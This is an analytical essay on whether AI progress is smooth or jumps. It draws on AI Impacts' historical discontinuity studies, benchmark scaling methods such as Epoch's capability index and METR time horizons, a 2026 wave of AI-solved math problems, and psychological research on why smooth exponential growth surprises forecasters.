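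The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the assumed trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that the jump still exceeds three thousand years if one leaves out the early gunpowder or assumes linear progress. A straight line through the same two points puts it at nearly four million years. The researchers called the jump robust because no reasonable choice of trend makes it disappear.

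Progress also sped up. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That implies explosive power doubled roughly every year and a half after 1945, compared with every 600 years before.

AI Impacts argues that the first nuclear weapon was bound to far exceed the old record because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. It finds this explanation for the suddenness more plausible than the common one, that a chain reaction starts only above a critical mass of material.

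The same bombs show no jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. An additional early nuclear bomb delivered the explosive power of a ton of TNT for about $16,800, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole programme is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar than TNT did.

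### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

In 1919 two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, flew across the Atlantic in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots. The previous record was 26 knots, set by an ocean liner in 1909. Liners had held the record at 11 knots in the early 1840s, so they had gained about 0.22 knots a year. At that pace, the extra 80 knots would have taken roughly 360 years. Ten years had passed, so the jump was about 350 years.

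Aircraft had become faster gradually before 1919. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the record average speed of a liner. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for the study to count as a jump. But its first flights covered only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles, so all the gains in speed since 1903 entered the record on a single day.

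A jump in one measure can therefore come from gradual progress in two others. Anyone who plotted aircraft range and speed would have seen both rising.

### Jumps that people saw coming

The transatlantic flight surprised few people who followed aviation. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it before the First World War, and several crews were preparing to compete once the war ended.

Someone watching rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957 in more detail. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed at the start, and to cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the study's record of weapons crossing the Atlantic had reached 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to beat the record by the equivalent of hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Rockets were improving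 faster than aeroplanes, so an observer could also have worked out that a missile would do this before aeroplanes closed the gap, leaving only the date uncertain.

The date was also the hard part to predict with nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear chain reactions and warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He could not have told the government that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

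With superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, a surprise and a jump came a year apart. Physicists understood the accepted theory, from 1957, to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. Although the discovery won a Nobel Prize, it was only 26 years ahead of a rather unclear trend, and AI Impacts did not class it as a robust jump. A jump of 140 years followed in 1987, when a related ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvin. By then laboratories were already searching that family of materials for higher temperatures.

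These cases show that people can foresee a jump, but not how often they do. AI Impacts recorded, for many of its jumps, whether its own researchers or whoever suggested the case had anticipated the jump. That record shows how well people today can guess which old graphs contain a jump, so it isn't evidence of what people expected at the time.

### How far to trust the base rate

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% with a large, robust jump is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Sempere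 guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much worse because most are based on an encyclopedia article and an impression. The true figure for an arbitrary technology is probably closer to Sempere's 8% than to 32%. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30% and acknowledged that the adjustment wasn't based on a principled calculation.

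The choice of metric is a deeper problem. One commenter on AI Impacts' follow-up objected that every invention has some measure and some period over which progress was smooth, so finding one proves nothing. The commenter's main example was the cost of nuclear explosives. Anyone can also construct a measure that jumps. The objection is right about an isolated example, but it is weaker when researchers name the measure beforehand and can say why people care about it.

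The study's results suggest distrusting measures of a single product feature. The 16 trends that tracked one feature, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the 6 that tracked roughly what a product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, averaged 0.3. A builder with enough money can put up a tower far taller than any other without any advance in technology. If the same holds for AI, a jump on one narrow benchmark should be more common, and mean less, than a jump in a broad measure of ability.

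Readers of Sempere's post argued over whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a jump. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was ten times as many as the record-holder of four months earlier. The record had grown about elevenfold in the preceding year, so GPT-3 was a little more than half a year ahead of the trend in size. Others replied that it was not a jump in how well language models predict text, because performance had improved with size as researchers expected from smaller models. A third view was that GPT-3 might still have been a jump in something more important than size or text prediction that nobody had been plotting, such as reasoning or writing code.

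The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of metric. Measured against exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876, and their displacement jumped six times. Both series also fit a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and measured against that they contain no ten-year jumps. The *Great Eastern*, the giant passenger ship of 1858, falls from about 400 years ahead of trend to between 11 and 13 when measured against a hyperbola. The seventeen warship jumps therefore resulted from the researchers' rule of trying only straight lines and exponentials. Changing the scale of the axis can have a similar effect.

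### Ten years is a long time in AI

AI Impacts set its ten-year threshold with centuries of data in mind. The threshold suits bridges and ships, but it is so high for most measures of AI that hardly any result could pass it. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported for its time horizon, ten years is 17 doublings, a factor of about 145,000. If the trend predicted a time horizon of one hour, a new model would count as a jump only if it could complete tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. On a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, where scores rise by 10 points or more a year, a ten-year jump is impossible from any starting score above zero.

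Even a crash programme might not produce a ten-year jump. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that spent $1 trillion when the largest known projects were spending about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest training runs was then growing so fast that this 10,000-fold increase would have been a jump of slightly under four years. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

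A lower threshold also needs justification, or every good month would count as a jump. One option is to divide the size of a jump by the length of the trend before it. The bomb's jump of 6,800 years followed a trend of 1,142 years, a ratio of about 6. The transatlantic flight's jump of 350 years followed a trend of 68 years, a ratio of about 5. The two ratios are similar, although the bomb's jump was about twenty times larger in years. The chess program of 2007 has a ratio of about 0.2. A jump of 1.5 years on an AI index with three years of history would have a ratio of 0.5, below everything in the table of ten events but above the chess result.

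The other option is to compare the jump with the ordinary scatter of results around the trend, as AI Impacts' researchers did by eye when deciding whether a jump was robust. If past scores on the index typically fell within 3 points of the line, a score 15 points above it stands out, whatever its size in years. If they often missed by 10 points, the same score could be little more than an unusually good result. With only three or four earlier points, as for many AI benchmarks, a researcher can hardly estimate either the scatter or the slope.

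## How the choice of scale makes progress look smooth or sudden

Every measure of a jump starts from a trend line, whose shape depends on the units of the vertical axis. The same results can form a straight line in one unit, an S-shaped curve in another and an exponential in a third, so a result can be called "on trend" only after someone picks a scale. Everybody measures the length of a bridge in metres or feet, but AI ability has no standard unit, so researchers have to construct one from test scores.

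### From scores to ability

The standard method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's slope, a, sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When a is large, the chance of a correct answer rises from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

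Suppose every question on a test has b = 0 and a = 1, and the best AI model's ability rises by one unit a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (θ) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

All three rows describe the same models, but someone who sees only the scores will report a surge in the middle years and then a stall. Under AI Impacts' formula, extending the earlier gain of 11 points a year gives a prediction of 38% for year 4, so the actual score counts as a jump of about 1.1 years. Two years later the same person might extend a line through the latest scores to an impossible 107% for year 7, then conclude from the actual 95% that progress had stalled. The bottom row shows exponential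 growth by a factor of 2.7 every year.

A steeper slope exaggerates the effect. If a is 3, the same steady gain in ability raises the score from 5% to 50% in one year and to 95% in the next.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of questions. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method relies on the benchmarks that models share. If an old model and a new one were both tested on an easy benchmark, their scores there show how far apart they are. The new model's score on a harder benchmark then shows how much harder that benchmark is. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because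 a score near 0% or 100% is a poor measure of ability.

Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gained a hypothetical 10 points a year, that improvement would take three and a half years on WeirdML and sixteen months on ARC-AGI, so only the ARC-AGI result would look like a breakthrough.

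The scores don't determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its unit is. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, one can compare differences, but it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

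Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models, but no release dates or information about computing power. When they afterwards plotted the best models' abilities against time, the points fell roughly on a straight line, apart from a speed-up in 2024. The yearly gain was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. So the steady trend wasn't built into the method, though it does depend on assuming an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that it fitted the data about equally well.

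### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about sudden gains that came with larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of cases. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then accuracy rose steeply.

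Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring had created many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%, and at a p of 99% it reaches 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden gain became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give either full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

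Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They had noticed that small models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers before their accuracy rose.

Scoring does not explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. On some tasks, including school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) found another cause. The sudden gains gradually disappeared as models got more practice on the kind of task in the test, which suggests that some small models had done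 poorly more because the format was unfamiliar than because they lacked ability.

Partial credit is also not always the better measure. An accountant can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. For the accountant, a sudden rise in fully correct answers is real, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

### Time horizons on two axes

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula as the ECI. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, and a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. The straight line on METR's logarithmic graph becomes an exponential curve on an ordinary axis, where the latest step always looks like a leap. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, this single version update gained more than all earlier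 AI models together. But the gain was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 for the climb from two-second tasks to 293 minutes.

One reason to prefer a logarithmic axis is that people's times on the same task seem to differ by ratios, with some people taking several times as long as others. In the AXRP interview, Rein explains that this is why METR averages the times with a geometric mean. But a linear axis may better reflect a model's value to an employer who pays by the hour, since a model that can do two-hour jobs might well be worth twice as much as one that can do one-hour jobs.

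Neither axis captures every kind of difficulty. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out as far as possible. Models could already answer olympiad questions but failed at fairly ordinary tasks, and METR hoped that task length would capture what the models lacked, something like the number of steps they can carry out in sequence.

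The ECI's steady climb and the time horizon's exponential growth are largely the same progress measured on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agree. A linear formula that converts their ability score into the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation between models. On that conversion, their steady yearly gain in ability multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

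However, changing the scale can't produce just any shape. A logarithm bends a curve gradually, so if results come close together and one step is ten times larger than its neighbours, that step will stand out on both a linear and a logarithmic axis. A sudden break appears or vanishes only when one of the scales is very steep at that point, as pass/fail scoring is at the pass mark.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

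Mathematical problems are scored strictly pass or fail, because an incomplete proof doesn't count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025. At the average pace of those 34 years, solving 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years instead of six months. Progress therefore jumped ahead by more than 33 years, well above AI Impacts' threshold of ten.

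The size of the jump depends on which list of problems is used to measure it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking them changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just come to light, but at that rate, 32 more would equal about six months of progress on the list.

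The surge may mean that AI's mathematical ability rose steadily and passed the level at which famous problems become solvable (the threshold reading), or that ability itself jumped above its trend (the jump reading). Under the formula from item response theory, the threshold reading needs no special assumptions. For example, if 100 problems have equal difficulty and a slope of 2, and ability starts three units below that difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the expected number solved is 0.2 in the first year, then 2, 12 and 50 in the next three.

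Real problems differ in difficulty, but many are probably just beyond the ability of the best mathematicians. A problem stays on a list of famous open problems only until mathematicians solve it, so the list contains nothing they found easy. An AI somewhat weaker than the best mathematicians would solve almost none of these problems, while a somewhat stronger one could solve many in a short time.

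The number of solved problems also depends on how many someone tries. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000. No human institution could have equally strong mathematicians work on 4,000 problems at once. Even with no change in ability, ten times as many attempts can produce up to ten times as many solutions, and publishing them together adds them all to the record on one day.

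Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the previous decade. A much higher AI share would have been the most obvious sign of a narrow new trick, since searching for counterexamples suits a fast machine that can run without rest, and such a trick would have favoured the view that progress jumped.

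FrontierMath is a better guide to ability because its problems have known answers. Its best score rose from 19% in the summer of 2025 to 40.7% at the end of that year, before the run of famous solutions began, and reached 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI could solve problems meant for top experts. Epoch AI expected AI to solve problems that no human had solved next, as a steady climb towards a threshold would suggest.

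The scores do not show a constant pace, though. Treating FrontierMath as a single item with a slope of 1 converts the three scores to abilities of −1.5, −0.4 and 2.8. Ability rose 1.1 units in roughly half a year and then 3.1 in under nine months, so the pace about doubled. Three points are too few to tell a change of pace from a jump, and the conversion is sensitive near 100%, so a final score of 90% would cut the second gain to 2.6. The most likely explanation for the famous problems is that ability crossed a threshold while also rising faster than before. The count of 32 is poor evidence for a jump in ability, since steady progress could also have produced it.

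To tell steady progress from a jump, researchers would have to give successive models the same problems and the same computing budget. If ability rose steadily, older models should have low but rising success rates, and models should solve easier problems before harder ones. If it jumped, one model should solve both easy and hard problems when its predecessor solved hardly any. When OpenAI announced the first ten solutions by its model Astra, thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how much better Astra was at mathematics than the previous leading models.

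Epoch AI has begun to collect suitable data with a benchmark of unsolved problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance, described in *About FrontierMath*. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August 2026, mostly less interesting ones. Solving mostly less interesting problems first fits the threshold reading, although significance is not the same as difficulty and three solutions are few.

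Partial results are another sign of gradual progress. Special cases made up 27% of OpenAI's October results, and a count of full solutions leaves them out. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced, was proved in two steps. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with Claude models. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving the October result without proving the whole hypothesis.

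### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis goes further and argues that general AI capability has no correct vertical axis. On a proper scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as one degree Celsius does at 10 degrees and at 30. Lewis thinks AI measures can reliably rank models, but not show how far apart they are. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better.

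Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the trait the test measures, then from that trait to what people care about. Each step can stretch the scale by an unknown amount. For example, sprint times measure a footballer's speed almost perfectly, and faster players are better, all else being equal, but nobody would rate a footballer's ability in proportion to speed.

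The ECI infers an underlying trait from benchmark scores by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Without this assumption, the data determine little more than the ranking of the models. Benchmark designers also write questions to separate the best models of the day, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the index. They also acknowledge that a single number hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on software tasks and worse on a benchmark that uses images, so adding more software benchmarks would raise Claude's score even if Claude stayed the same.

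On Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that a stream of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step seem less impressive, or that sparse data on older models distorted the index. Lewis sees no reason to expect the index to match people's impressions, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals.

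The intervals do depend on assumptions, as Lewis says, but some assumptions work better than others. Ho and colleagues' combined ability score predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75% of the variation, and the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare. A scale that predicts results it wasn't built from is a better basis for identifying a trend break than one that predicts nothing. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on the ECI should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

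Lewis also accepts that intuition can rule out absurd scales. Capability is surely closer to proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the power of 250. People can also compare large gaps. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. People could therefore recognise a huge jump in capability without an exact unit, but they might not recognise a modest bend in the curve.

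Other scales can be used without a theory of capability because people care about the units themselves. For a mathematician, the 32 solved problems are a jump however the underlying ability changed. Lewis similarly considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. Forecasters who use economic measures still have to choose which curve to extend. One commenter on Lewis's post, who liked revenue as a measure, noted that if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

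## Why surprised forecasters say little about the shape of the curve

When AI beats a forecast, it is tempting to conclude that progress jumped. That conclusion assumes that steady progress would not have surprised the forecaster, which is doubtful for most forecasts of AI. The argument against the conclusion has three premises:

1. A forecast reports the forecaster's own model of AI progress. The model may be a fitted curve, a rule of thumb or a feeling that a benchmark is hard. A miss shows that something in the model was wrong, but not what.
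2. Smooth progress often surprises people, especially when it is exponential.
3. People can foresee jumps, as they did with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

If these premises are true, surprise is almost as likely without a jump as with one, so it is weak evidence of a jump. The argument depends mostly on the claim that smooth progress surprises people. If it rarely did, a surprise would usually mean that something had changed.

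A jump can even lead forecasters to overestimate the progress that will follow. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest's respondents who forecast before o3 were around 30% too low at the median, while those who forecast afterwards were around 10% too high.

### Splitting a miss into two parts

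A little arithmetic separates what a miss shows about the curve from what it shows about the forecaster:

outcome − forecast = (outcome − trend extrapolation) + (trend extrapolation − forecast)

The first bracket is the departure from the trend, which does not depend on the forecast. The second bracket is the distance between the forecast and the trend. That distance was fixed on the day of the forecast, so later AI progress cannot have caused it.

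A quantity that doubles every year might go 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to equal the last one predicts 12 after seeing 4 and 8, and 24 after seeing 16.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Trend extrapolation | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Outcome | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Outcome − trend extrapolation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trend extrapolation − forecast | 4 | 8 | 16 |

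The quantity stays on its exponential trend. The forecast is always 25% below the outcome, and the quantity always reaches the predicted level about five months early. The miss in points doubles each year only because the quantity does. A growing miss in points is therefore no sign of acceleration when the quantity grows exponentially.

Now suppose the outcome in year 4 is 40 instead of 32. The forecaster predicted 24, so the miss is 16 points, but only 8 of those are a departure from the trend. The other 8 come from the forecaster's habit of repeating the last gain.

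A forecaster's miss is the sum of two gaps, one between the outcome and the trend and the other between the trend and the forecast. The first gap is the same for every forecaster. On FrontierMath, LEAP's public panel missed the end-of-2025 result by 4 points more than the experts did, and that entire difference comes from the second gap. Surveying a thousand more people would not provide more evidence about whether progress departed from the trend.

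### How far a surprise should move a belief

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters are surprised 90% of the time when progress jumps and 70% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

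Someone who gave a jump a 10% chance can update on the forecasters' surprise by imagining 1,000 such cases. Progress jumps in 100 of them and surprises the forecasters in 90 of those. It stays on trend in the other 900 and surprises the forecasters in 630 of those. Jumps account for 90 of the 720 surprises, so the probability of a jump rises only from 10% to 12.5%.

With the same numbers, the absence of surprise is more informative, because forecasters are usually surprised whether or not there is a jump. They are not surprised in 10 of the cases with a jump and 270 of the cases without one, so a lack of surprise lowers the probability of a jump from 10% to 3.6%.

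### Why smooth growth surprises people

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias". W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published a classic experiment on it in 1975. In these experiments, people see a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the last, and estimate how it continues. According to Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people correctly apply a constant growth factor, but one that is far too small. They typically account for less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who uses exactly a fifth of it treats growth of 172% per step as growth of 22%.

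Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students the same curve, rising from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. The correct continuation was about 8,100. The curves they fitted to the students' answers imply typical estimates of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers attribute this to people judging growth from the first few differences, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together. If this carries over to AI, frequent releases of slightly better models could make steady exponential progress harder to foresee than a few widely spaced releases would.

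The bias is large even among educated people who know about it. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 students at Swiss universities to imagine a country with 974 infections. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked participants to answer intuitively, without a calculator.

| Growth, as described to the students | Correct answer after 30 days | Median answer | Share of answers that were too low |
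|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

For fast growth, between 67% and 90% of answers were too low even though the curve was smooth, so the 70% in the calculation above is plausible. More than 80% of the students thought that most of the others had guessed too low on the fast-growth question. For slower growth described by its doubling time, most people did not guess too low. How often a smooth curve surprises people therefore depends on how fast it grows and how it is described.

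People also tend to remember exponential growth they have lived through as nearly linear. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a study from the same month, in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Someone who remembers the past this way may see a break in a smooth curve, because the latest results lie above the straight line they remember.

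The weakness is specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. A logarithmic axis, which straightens the curve, helps. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. Volunteers underestimated most when the graph had an ordinary axis stretched to fit a much larger outbreak.

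These experiments asked for quick judgements. Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds per problem, while a member of a forecasting panel can use a spreadsheet. But a calculator can fix only errors of arithmetic, which Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish from a general misunderstanding of exponential growth.

Energy forecasts are better evidence about professional forecasters. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. Yet many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. Professionals can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A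 sudden change in the technology can hardly explain an error that lasts for decades.

### Errors in AI forecasts that need no new jump

Todd, whose own forecasts were often too low, has published an explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often set forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but AI progress stayed on the faster one.

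Suppose the record time horizon is one hour, and that it doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. In sixteen months, the old trend leads to 4 hours and the new one to 16. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will last can reasonably hedge by predicting 8 hours, which is halfway between them in doublings. If the new trend continues, the forecast will be half the actual figure, even though progress has not departed from that trend. The miss is a delayed effect of a break that happened before the forecast, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second break.

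Todd's other error was to read a logarithmic curve as a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. The S-shaped curve that relates ability to test scores gives nearly the same answer. With a slope of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.7 units of ability and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.2. But Todd's rule that every doubling is an equal step works only for low scores. Going from 40% to 80% takes 1.8 units, more than twice as much as either of the earlier doublings.

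Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and reports that later forecasts were more accurate. Todd made this diagnosis in hindsight, but the improvement after the correction is some evidence that it is right. Todd also admits to not putting enough weight on further acceleration, so these two errors may not explain the whole miss.

Another reason the forecast for famous mathematics problems was very low is that Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. That expectation can be wrong even if both abilities improve at a constant pace.

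Wrong starting values are a more ordinary cause. The outdated revenue figure in AI Digest's survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14.1 billion from that figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one, so the outdated figure alone would have lowered the forecast by $5.1 billion. Starting values can also be too high. Respondents saw a FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3, which came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, measured 18.7%.

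Some forecasters in the survey didn't extend a trend. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote and found that many expected the benchmark to be hard. Many also thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Those respondents were partly predicting what companies would publish, and getting that wrong isn't evidence about the pace of AI.

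Forecasters can also misjudge how much money developers will spend. Suppose a score rises by 10 points whenever computing power grows tenfold, and computing power has grown tenfold every two years. A forecaster who understands this relationship but thinks investors will soon lose patience might expect only one more tenfold increase in the next four years. If investment continues as before, the score rises by 20 points instead of 10, which is on trend. If investment speeds up and computing power grows a thousandfold, the score rises by 30 points, which breaks the trend over time even though the relationship between score and computing power hasn't changed.

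Predicting a date is harder still, because the forecaster needs to know how far away the goal is as well as the pace of progress. A forecaster can be right about the main cause of progress and still be decades out on the date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at one example, Ajeya Cotra's influential Biological Anchors report from the early 2020s. Cotra correctly predicted the AI boom and expected AI to keep improving as developers scaled up their models. But her forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible.

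### When a surprise is good evidence

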